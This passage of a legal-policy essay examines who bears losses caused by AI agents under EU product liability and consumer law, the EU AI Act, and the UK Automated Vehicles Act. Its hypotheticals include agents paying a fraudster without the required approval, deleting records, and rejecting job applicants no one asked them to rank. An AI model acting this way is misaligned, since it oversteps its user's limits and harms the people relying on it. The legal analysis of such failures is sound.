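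When a case remains too difficult to prove, often because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. Under the preamble, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions. They resemble the ones that Cheong and colleagues proposed against whichever party holds the evidence. They could matter more to users than strict liability, since few people could prove a defect in a language model from the outside.

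### Free frameworks and the companies that build on them

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects a volunteer who posts a framework online and, in principle, a non-profit such as the OpenClaw foundation. Software is not exempt merely because it is free, since the Directive also covers products that businesses give away. OpenAI gives away its Agents SDK but sells models for use with it, so a court could well decide that it supplies the SDK commercially. OpenAI might answer that it published only source code, which the preamble treats as information rather than a product.

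A company that builds a commercial product on free software is also liable for defects in that software. If the defect is in a paid model, an injured person can claim full compensation from either the product company or the model supplier. The model supplier can avoid liability by proving that the product company's design caused the defect, for example because the company gave the agent an unrestricted deletion tool.

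The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A property firm in Dublin that assembled its own repairs agent from free components could therefore be strictly liable to a tenant injured by a fallen ceiling, and the volunteers who made the components would not share that liability. The firm would be safer under the Directive if it bought a finished agent, though the tenant could still sue it for negligence.

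No contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it. But a contract can still limit what one company recovers from another. In the example of the deleted maintenance records, if the product company compensates the tenant, a valid cap in the model supplier's terms could leave the product company bearing most of the loss. The Directive even lets a company that uses a small software maker's component agree not to seek repayment from that maker. The Directive therefore moves losses from injured people to suppliers, but it doesn't ensure that the supplier with the most control bears them.

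### Family photographs and a customer database

Suppose the same defect causes an agent to delete a family's photographs and a small company's customer database in Germany. The database costs €60,000 to rebuild, but only the family can claim under the Directive.

The company's claim fails on two grounds. Only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation, and the Directive covers lost data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. A self-employed person would meet the first condition but could fail the second, because the preamble excludes data with any professional use. The Directive treats physical property more generously. If a defective charger burned a translator's laptop, she could claim for the laptop as long as she also used it privately, but not for the translations on it.

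| Loss | Can the person claim under the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photographs | Yes | The data is private |
| A company's customer database | No | A company is not a natural person, and the data is for work |
| A family photograph also used on a business website | Probably not | Any professional use excludes data |
| A house deposit sent to a fraudster | No | The loss is purely financial |
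| A tenant's injury from a fallen ceiling | Yes | The Directive covers bodily injury |

According to the preamble, the Directive excludes professional data because of the risk of too many lawsuits. That concern is fair for large firms, which can negotiate contracts and pay for backups. The exclusion is harder to justify for a self-employed translator, who usually accepts standard terms as a consumer does.

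The family's right to claim may also be worth less than it seems. Suppose a specialist recovers the photographs for €1,200 and a court puts 25 percent of the fault on the family for keeping no backup. The supplier would owe €900, even if its terms set a lower cap. If the family had kept a full backup, there would be no material loss to compensate. If the 15 years of photographs are gone for good, the family could win its case and receive very little, because the photographs have almost no market value and compensation for distress depends on national law. German law generally allows it for harm to a person's body, health or freedom, not for lost possessions.

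### Whether a consumer can be responsible for "all Actions"

The homebuyer whose agent paid $30,000 to a fraudster could not use the Product Liability Directive even if she lived in the EU. She would have to sue for breach of contract, and the supplier would cite its terms in its defense. The 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13/EEC) could then help her, because it protects people who make contracts for purposes outside their trade or profession.

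A term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice said that national courts should look for an imbalance by comparing the consumer's position with the one she would have under national law without the term. To assess good faith, they should ask whether a supplier dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the supplier performs badly.

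Anthropic's European terms make the user responsible for "all Actions". No court seems to have ruled on a clause like this. The supplier might first argue that the clause defines the main subject of the contract, since courts do not review such clauses for fairness if the wording is plain. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because the main subject is access to the service in return for a fee, and the clause only settles what happens when the service goes wrong.

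Without the clause, national law would normally hold the homebuyer responsible for her own carelessness and the supplier responsible for a service that did not meet the contract. If the clause also makes her bear losses from the supplier's failures, it clearly creates an imbalance. In negotiations, she might well have accepted responsibility for the tasks she chose and the accounts she connected, but it is hard to imagine her accepting it for payments the agent made without asking, after she had told it to ask first.

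The supplier's best reply is to read its clause narrowly. "Responsible" might mean only that the user is answerable to third parties, and Anthropic's European terms separately recognise the user's right to a service of satisfactory quality. When a term is ambiguous, courts must prefer the reading that favours the consumer. This argument could save the clause, but the supplier would lose most of the protection it wanted.

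A court that found the clause unfair could not rewrite it into a fair one, because the Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national courts must disregard an unfair term rather than revise it. A supplier would therefore be wise to write the exception for broken limits itself, or it could lose the reasonable part of the clause too.

Even if a court struck out the clause, the homebuyer would still have to show that the service fell short of the contract. That is much easier if the agent ignored an approval setting than if it acted on a convincing forgery. The company with the deleted database cannot use the 1993 directive. German courts do review standard terms between businesses, though less strictly than consumer terms, so the company might do better there than in other member states.

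### The Munich ruling on checking Google's summaries

A German case about search results tested whether users can protect themselves by checking. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop publishing false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The summary said there were signs of fraud and described how the supposed scam worked. Its first source, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers.

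The publishers complained on 2 February. Google directed them to an online form and three weeks later asked for more information. In court it argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should not blindly trust AI. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not usually release anyone from liability for a false statement. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline that readers understand without reading the article. It added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link. An agent would likewise lose much of its usefulness if its user had to confirm everything it does.

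The judges held Google responsible partly because it had control. They reasoned that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and that it could compare the summaries with their sources. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court applied a very unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

Four days later LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a different view of who controls such summaries. A perfume company complained that Google's AI listed cheap imitations of its scents under their trademarked names. Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it plays an active part in the use and has direct or indirect control over it. The court held that Google did not steer the content of its summaries, because the content depended on what other websites had published. It also thought users would understand that they were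 reading a summary of other people's material.

The two rulings are compatible, since one concerned reputation and the other trademarks. The facts also differed, because the Berlin court described summaries of what websites had published, whereas the Munich summary contained claims that were in none of its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and warns that the Munich approach could lead suppliers to filter too much. But the Berlin court's idea of control is narrow. Google chooses the model, decides how it summarises and can switch the feature off, even if it does not choose the words. An agent's supplier has similar powers, and a deletion by the agent is harder to blame on other people's websites.

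The Munich ruling is a temporary injunction and may not last. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying the decision was not yet final, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that by mid-June the company was set to appeal. The publishers had also not agreed to any terms, so the court did not have to decide whether a supplier can require its own customers to check for mistakes. But it did reject the assumption behind such a clause, that the chance to check moves responsibility from the company that made the mistake to the person who failed to catch it.

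### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It would have made it easier for both people and companies to claim under national laws that require proof of fault, for any loss that those laws compensate. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did, but the claimant would normally still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

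Critics of the proposal thought the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act already covered most of what it addressed. They wanted to see how those laws worked before adding another, which is a sensible way to avoid overlapping rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that withdrawing it would leave companies and victims with different rules in different countries, which would benefit the largest technology firms.

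Voss had a point about the gap, since the company with the deleted database may have no contract with the model supplier and cannot use the Product Liability Directive. The withdrawn proposal might have given the company access to evidence and a presumption of causation, if national law compensated the loss and either the system counted as high-risk or causation was excessively difficult to prove. But the proposal would also have made some users easier to sue. Courts could have applied the presumption against a firm that failed to monitor a high-risk system or follow its instructions, even if the supplier had not given the firm the means to monitor it well.

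## The EU AI Act's duties for deployers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and follow the instructions for using them. It also requires suppliers to build several controls into these systems that terms of service rarely promise. In that respect, the Act comes closer than the contracts and liability laws discussed so far to matching users' duties to the control they have. But its detailed rules cover only a short list of uses and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

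### Who is a deployer, and of what

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. This definition excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity", so neither the homebuyer whose agent paid a fraudster nor the family whose photographs an agent deleted is a deployer.

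The main duties, in Article 26, apply only to deployers of high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. Others are because their provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

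Writing code, paying bills and answering repair emails are not on the list. If PocketOS had been a European company, it would have had no duties as a deployer under Article 26, and Cursor would have had no duty under the Act to give it a stop button. Most of the losses in the earlier examples also fall outside these rules. For ordinary agents, a deployer's main duty is to support its staff's understanding of AI, and the Act has stated since July 2026 that deployers do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

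The exemption for personal use spares consumers some paperwork, but it doesn't give them any more control. Consumer agents are rarely high-risk, so their suppliers usually don't have to build in the oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Days before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

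The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act, so without them a supplier has to work out for itself what counts as adequate oversight of an agent.

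Systems already in use get more time. If a supplier has put a recruitment agent on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules do not apply to the supplier or its customers until the agent's design changes significantly. (Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so the supplier would decide when its customers' duties begin by choosing when to replace it.

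### Article 26 duty by duty

Each of the deployer's duties depends on the provider to a different extent.

| Duty | What the deployer must do | Where the provider comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Take technical and organisational measures to use the system as instructed | Writes the instructions |
| Oversee | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Indicates the oversight measures |
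| Check input data | Make sure the data is relevant and representative enough | The duty covers only data the deployer controls |
| Monitor | Watch how the system operates and pass relevant information to the provider | Explains in the instructions what to watch |
| Suspend | Stop using the system, and alert the provider and the authorities, if even correct use may be dangerous | Receives the warning |
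| Keep logs | Store them for at least six months | The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control |
| Inform people | Tell workers, and anyone about whom the system helps make decisions | No role |

The limits on input data and logs are easy to overlook. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The summary at the top leaves out this condition, so a manager who read only that would think the duty applied to every deployer. If an agent's logs are on the supplier's servers, the supplier has to keep them.

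Article 26 excuses the deployer from keeping the supplier's logs, which is fair because the deployer cannot store what it does not have. But the article does not give the deployer a right to see those logs, which makes it less helpful when something goes wrong.

The oversight duty has no such limit, and it requires an employer to do more than name someone on a form. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that many companies point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. It recommends recording who reviews the system, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, and whom they should call.

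This duty could protect employees as well as the public. If the property firm's repairs agent were high-risk, Article 26 would require the firm to give its office manager the authority to refuse approval and the support to find out what is being approved. An approval button with no time to read the reports would not be enough. If the firm failed to provide that authority and support, it would be in breach regardless of who clicked the button.

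The clearest control deployers have is suspension, since any firm can stop using a product. But suspending an agent only prevents further harmful actions and does nothing about those it has already taken. The deployer also has to notice the danger first, which depends on what the provider lets it see.

### What the provider must build in

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and that explain how to collect and interpret its logs. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that acts alone for hours needs stronger measures than a program that suggests a score.

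These two articles, along with the Act's rules on risk management and logging, cover most of the six kinds of operational control.

| Control | What the Act requires of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| See | People can monitor it, notice anomalies and interpret its output |
| Limit | No particular control, but the provider must reduce risks by design as far as is feasible |
| Approve | Nothing in general, though two people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification |
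| Stop | A stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
| Undo | People can override or reverse its output |
| Inspect | Automatic logs |

Article 14's requirement of a safe state matters for agents because stopping one halfway through moving a set of files may leave some files in neither place. A provider that adds a stop button but does not handle unfinished steps would not meet the requirement.

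The rule on reversing a system's output fits agents less well. Its drafters seem to have had predictions and recommendations in mind, which a person can ignore. A recruiter can reverse a ranking but can't take back rejections that an agent has already emailed to a hundred applicants.

Suppliers could also exploit a weak point in Article 14. The provider must build oversight into the system where this is technically feasible and appropriate, but it may leave other measures to the deployer. A supplier could therefore build in very little and tell its customers to have a person check every result, as consumer terms already do. Regulators could object that nobody can check a fast agent that way, so the measure doesn't match the agent's autonomy. The evidence on whether human overseers catch errors in practice is discouraging.

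### Whether this already matches control to responsibility

For high-risk systems, the Act's regulatory duties largely match each party's control. The provider has to make the system controllable, the deployer has to use the controls, and two of the deployer's duties apply only as far as its control extends. A firm that follows good instructions with competent staff has done most of what Article 26 requires, even if the agent makes a mistake.

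The match is incomplete, however, because Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not the deployer's own money or data. A recruitment agent that treats applicants fairly but sometimes deletes the employer's files could serve those aims and still do the employer serious harm.

The Act also sets the required controls according to the system's risk and autonomy, not the liability that a contract puts on the user. Suppose two suppliers sell identical recruitment agents, but one accepts liability for the agent's errors and the other disclaims all of it. Article 14 requires the same controls from both. If control had to be proportionate to responsibility, the second supplier would have to provide more controls, or its disclaimer would be unenforceable.

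### A firm of 20 people ranks its job applicants

Suppose that in January 2028 a 20-employee architecture firm in Antwerp advertises a job and receives 120 applications. It asks a newly released general-purpose agent to read them, score each applicant and put the best ten at the top. A partner reads those ten and hires someone. The agent sends rejections to the other 110.

This is a high-risk use, since Annex III includes recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts CVs as an example. The partner's final decision doesn't change this, because there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). That seems right, since the partner never saw 110 of the applications. The Act does exempt some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and scoring applicants on their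 abilities and careers almost certainly counts as profiling.

It is harder to tell who the provider is. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to general-purpose products. If a supplier presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the supplier's examples or marketing promote them.

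So the firm's position depends on what the supplier has published. The table follows the draft guidelines and the amended Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain.

| The supplier's materials | Likely provider | What the supplier owes the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the agent for hiring | Supplier | Instructions and built-in oversight |
| Present it as fit for any task and exclude nothing | Supplier | Instructions and built-in oversight |
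| Forbid hiring in the terms, but show the agent sorting CVs in an advertisement | Supplier | Instructions and built-in oversight |
| Limit it to other tasks, such as bookkeeping, without ruling out a change to high-risk use | The firm | Documents, known failures and technical access |
| Clearly rule out any high-risk use | The firm | Probably nothing |

In the last two rows, the firm has made a system high-risk by changing its purpose, so Article 25 treats the firm as the provider. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on someone else's, although in the case of rebranding a contract can allocate the provider's duties differently.

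DLA Piper (2026) presents the view that because users decide what to do with a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT, they define its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations. This would make many more users into providers. The view matches how people talk about general-purpose tools, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the intended purpose by what the provider intends and publishes. It would also let a supplier advertise an agent for every use without being responsible for any particular one.

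The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft guidelines gave the public until 23 July 2026 to comment. Suppliers had good reason to object to the paragraph on general-purpose products, because it could make an agent high-risk based on a web page that exaggerates what it can do.

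### What happens when the ban is clear

Suppose the supplier has followed the guidelines in full. Its terms, help pages and advertisements all say that customers must not use the agent for hiring or any other high-risk purpose. The firm does so anyway, perhaps because nobody there read any of this material.

As the provider, the firm must set up a risk management system, write technical documentation, test for accuracy, assess its own compliance and register the AI system in an EU database. The Act lets small companies use a simplified form for the documentation and scale their quality management to their size. But the firm may still not know what data the supplier trained the model on or which applicants the model tends to underrate. The firm could run some tests itself, such as submitting the same CV under different names, but it could not correct the model if the rankings changed.

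When someone else becomes the provider, the original supplier normally has to cooperate. Since the amendments, that includes handing over technical documentation where relevant, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the new provider access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The Antwerp firm would have all of a provider's duties without a right to this help.

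For general-purpose agents, the duty to cooperate may rarely apply. Suppliers that exclude high-risk uses are usually exempt from it. Under the draft guidelines, a supplier that does not exclude them is usually the provider already, so nobody needs to take over that role. The duty still applies in narrower cases, such as the bookkeeping agent in the table, or a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought.

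The firm could argue that the general-purpose agent is now a component of its own high-risk system, and rely on another paragraph of Article 25. That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or other component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It has no exception for suppliers that forbade the use. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this argument, because doing so would make the exception for clear bans almost pointless. The supplier could also close the firm's account.

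The written agreement is more useful to a company that sets out to build a recruitment product with its suppliers' consent. If the company used LangChain's free framework and a paid model from Anthropic, Anthropic would have to agree in writing on what it will provide, but LangChain would not, because Article 25 exempts free and open-source components. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that gives away such a model under an open licence still has to make a written agreement with anyone who builds a high-risk system on it.

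Small companies may gain little from these negotiations. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, observes that companies at the end of the supply chain often bear too much of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. The 2026 amendments strengthen their position a little by allowing fines for breaches of the duties to cooperate and to make a written agreement.

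The result seems fair to the Antwerp firm. It broke a clear rule that it could easily have followed by reading the applications itself or buying a product made for recruitment. A supplier that has in good faith ruled out hiring as a use for its agent should not have to document the agent for that use. In practice, Article 25 discourages small firms from using such agents for hiring, which is sensible given the interests of the 110 applicants.

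The argument is weaker if the supplier knows that customers ignore the ban. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code shows that suppliers can check what an agent is about to do, and a supplier could have its agent refuse to rank job applicants. If it relies on a sentence in its terms instead, while its agent ranks applicants for thousands of customers, it keeps the technical control and passes the legal duty to them. The draft guidelines might not cover this case, because they focus more on how a supplier presents its product than on which tasks the product will carry out.

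### How well the Act fits agents

The AI Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, from the London law firm Bristows, agrees and argues that agents are more likely than earlier AI to trigger the Act's main requirements because they act on their surroundings.

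MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that early remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, prompted questions about whether agents always count as AI systems under the Act. The doubt seems small for the agents in this field. The Act's definition covers machines that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that affect physical or virtual environments, and an agent that reads an inbox and books a plumber fits this definition.

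The amended Act now mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the technologies an outside assessment body is qualified to examine. Among the uses in Annex III, the list currently matters only for biometric systems. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example, assesses its own compliance.

Suppose the Antwerp firm used one agent to summarise applications, another to score the summaries and a third to write to the applicants. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat the three as a single system if together they served a high-risk purpose, so that nobody could avoid the rules by splitting up the work. A separate tool that only booked interview rooms would not be part of that system.

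If the firm had itself connected the agents from three suppliers, it would still have to establish who the provider of the combined system was. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, adds that other guidelines will cover substantial modification, which matters for agents because their suppliers change them often.

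It is also unclear how much a user has to do to change a system's purpose. Data Protection Report lists creating an agent to sift CVs alongside the ways of becoming a provider under Article 25. That fits a firm that sets up an agent to handle every vacancy, but less so a manager who once pastes four CVs into a chat window and asks which is best. The manager has misused the product, but it would be odd if one question created a new AI system that the firm had to register.

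A more basic difficulty is that the provider must set the intended purpose before the system reaches the market, but an agent works out many of its steps afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the ability to break a goal into smaller tasks among the features that distinguish agents from other AI. Suppose the firm's office manager asks the agent to clear the inbox while she is on holiday. The agent finds the applications, ranks them and rejects most of them. The supplier had forbidden this use and the manager had not asked for it, so no person decided to change the agent's purpose.

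A regulator could still hold the firm responsible for letting an agent work in an inbox where applications were arriving. But Article 25 covers deployers and others who modify a system's purpose, and the firm could reasonably answer that it had modified nothing. It would be better to ask whether the supplier should have foreseen that its agent might do this. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for foreseeable misuse, but the supplier maintains that its system was never high-risk.

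### Fines, but no compensation

Regulators can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26, or a provider that breaches its own duties, up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. If the Antwerp firm has a turnover of €2.5 million, it could be fined at most €75,000 for one of these breaches. A supplier with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

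National authorities will supervise most deployers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise most agents whose supplier also developed the underlying model. If a recruitment agent goes wrong, one authority may therefore investigate the firm's oversight of the agent while another investigates whether the supplier made that oversight possible.

None of the money from these fines goes to the people harmed. Suppose the agent marked down an applicant because of a career gap when she was on maternity leave. Under the Act she can complain to a regulator and ask the firm to explain the agent's part in the decision. To get compensation she has to use other laws, such as those against discrimination. The firm's breach of Article 26 may help her case, but how much it helps depends on national law.

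The Act also barely regulates the contract between the firm and its supplier. If the firm pays the applicant €10,000 because of a fault in a recruitment agent that it bought and used correctly, the supplier may still rely on a contract term that caps its liability at 12 months' fees. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act would have partly remedied this by making unfair terms, including exclusions of liability for gross negligence, unenforceable when a supplier of tools or components for high-risk AI imposed them on a small company. The final Act dropped this rule and allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms.

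## The UK Automated Vehicles Act and proposals to match control to responsibility

The EU's AI Act does little to stop suppliers passing losses to users by contract. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a more direct rule for cars. The person in the driver's seat commits no offence through the way an authorised car drives itself, and a company is responsible for its driving instead. The person becomes responsible again after the car has given them time to take over.

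### How responsibility moves with control

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs a person to watch the road, as Uber's did in Tempe, does not qualify, so a manufacturer cannot make up for unreliable software by having a driver monitor it.

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or individual that takes responsibility for how the car drives and is named on a public register. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties. The tenant with the fallen ceiling, by contrast, would have to work out which of several companies to sue.

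The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. They must be awake, sober and licensed to drive, but they don't have to watch the road. They may not use a mobile phone, but they may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off if they need to take over.

| Situation | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | The company |
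| The car has asked the user to take over, and the time allowed is still running | The company |
| The time has run out and the user has not taken over | The user, unless the car then fails to deal safely with the situation |
| The user has taken over | The user, except for an offence that the car set in motion and careful driving could not prevent |
| The user has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation | The user |

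The user also remains responsible for tolls, and for where the car is parked if they choose to leave it there.

A regulator can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, but the company does not take on the driver's criminal liability. Regulatory action is more suitable for a company than a driving conviction would be, because the same fault may be in thousands of cars.

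During the handover, a person could again have responsibility without control, so the Act regulates it closely. The user must be able to perceive the request to take over, even with a disability, and must have enough time to prepare and do so. The car must keep driving safely until then. By contrast, Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. The Act sets no minimum time, but a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds.

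One weakness of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is that a user who claims immunity must prove that the car was driving itself and that the time for taking over had not run out. The car's data will often be the only good evidence. The government is considering making companies keep this data for 39 months, mainly so that insurers can settle claims, but a user facing prosecution would need it just as much.

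### A law that mostly has not started

No driver benefits from this immunity yet. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which will set the standard for safe driving. A consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the responsible minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament that the statement would come before it in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole scheme to be running in the second half of that year.

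Two smaller parts of the Act are further along. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated taxis and buses began on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to the public as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. No similar rule stops a supplier from advertising that its AI agent finds ways to help before the user asks while requiring the user, in its terms of service, to oversee everything the agent does.

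Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first paid rides in self-driving cars on 3 September. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the rides used the older licensing system for private hire cars, not the new rules. Under this system, a licensed driver, whose job is much the same as Rafaela Vasquez's was in Tempe, must sit ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while software is driving.

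The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe. By then, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. So although the Act is a carefully designed model for AI agents, nobody knows how well it works.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

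The Act suggests a general rule that nobody should have to answer for a risk unless they had effective control over it in time to prevent the harm. A stop button that works only after the agent has deleted the files would not give the user that control, nor would an approval prompt that hides information the user needs.

The case for this rule is economic as well as moral. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

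Suppose a supplier sells a bookkeeping agent to 2,000 small firms. Each year the agent deletes the accounts of 20 firms, costing each £10,000. It also sends payments to out-of-date bank accounts for 40 firms that forgot to update their records, costing each £2,000.

The supplier could prevent 90 percent of the deletion losses by adding a two-day delay, at a cost of £30,000 a year. The firms could prevent the same share by keeping separate backups, at £80 each. The supplier could prevent 90 percent of the payment losses by having staff phone every payee, at a cost of £300,000. The firms could prevent 75 percent by checking their own records, at £20 each.

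| Total yearly cost, including remaining losses | Deleted accounts | Payments to old bank accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | £200,000 | £80,000 |
| The supplier acts | £50,000 | £308,000 |
| The firms act | £180,000 | £60,000 |

The supplier should bear the deletion losses, and the firms should bear the misdirected payments. A contract that makes users responsible for everything assigns the payment losses correctly but not the deletion losses. A firm that knew the true risk of deletion would spend £80 on a backup to avoid an expected loss of £90. If it thought deletions were ten times rarer than they are, it would not buy the backup, and the supplier's only financial reason to add the delay would be its reputation.

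In theory the firms could pay the supplier to add the delay, for only £15 each, whatever the contract said about liability. But they would have to know the failure rate and be able to negotiate, and people who click through standard terms can't do either.

The example also shows a limit of the control rule. The firms had some control over the deletions, because they could have kept backups, so the rule alone would not excuse them. The rule can exclude a party who could do nothing, but choosing between two parties who could both have acted depends on what acting would have cost each of them. When nobody could have prevented a loss, someone still has to pay for it, but the rule doesn't determine who.

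### Three ways to apply the rule to agents

A legislator could make a responsibility clause unenforceable wherever the user lacked control. British motor insurance law already has a similar rule, which limits one exclusion to things the insured person could have done differently. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a policy may exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries only if they result from forbidden software changes that the person made or knew about, or from failing to install an update that the person knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

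In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would strike out unreasonable limits on a developer's liability, though it does not use control as the test of what is unreasonable. A narrow version for agents would free users from responsibility for actions that break limits the users set. That would have protected the homebuyer whose agent paid $30,000 without asking. However, someone has to go to court, or at least to arbitration, to have a clause struck out.

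Legislators could instead require suppliers to provide particular controls, such as a stop button, a way to undo actions, logs and spending limits. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires some of these for high-risk systems. A draft bill by US Senator Mark Warner, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require some for agents that act for people on large online platforms. It would let users limit what an agent may do and easily withdraw its authority. The agent would have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It could not pass its authority to another agent without specific permission.

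Warner's bill would also require agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations. No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) presented the bill in July as a way to make agents act in their users' best interests.

The bill does not require an undo function or a spending limit, so an agent could lose a user's money while she watched in real time. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties, but for that purpose the bill attributes an agent's violations to its provider if there is "a pattern or practice" of them, so one lost deposit might not be enough.

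The simplest approach is to cap the user's loss. Under Regulation E, a bank customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer owes at most $50. Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin defended such limits for consumer payments in 1987, arguing that banks can spread losses and invest in preventing them, while a small liability is enough to keep customers careful.

A £500 cap would work well for the bookkeeping agent's deletions. The supplier would owe £9,500 to each of 20 firms, or £190,000 a year, so it would have reason to spend £30,000 on the delay, and nobody would have to prove who controlled what. But the same cap would make the supplier cover £60,000 a year in losses from payments to old bank accounts, which only the firms could prevent cheaply. The supplier would probably add £30 to each firm's bill, so careful firms would pay for careless ones. A cap therefore suits consumers with small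 claims better than businesses, which can more easily afford a dispute over who was at fault.

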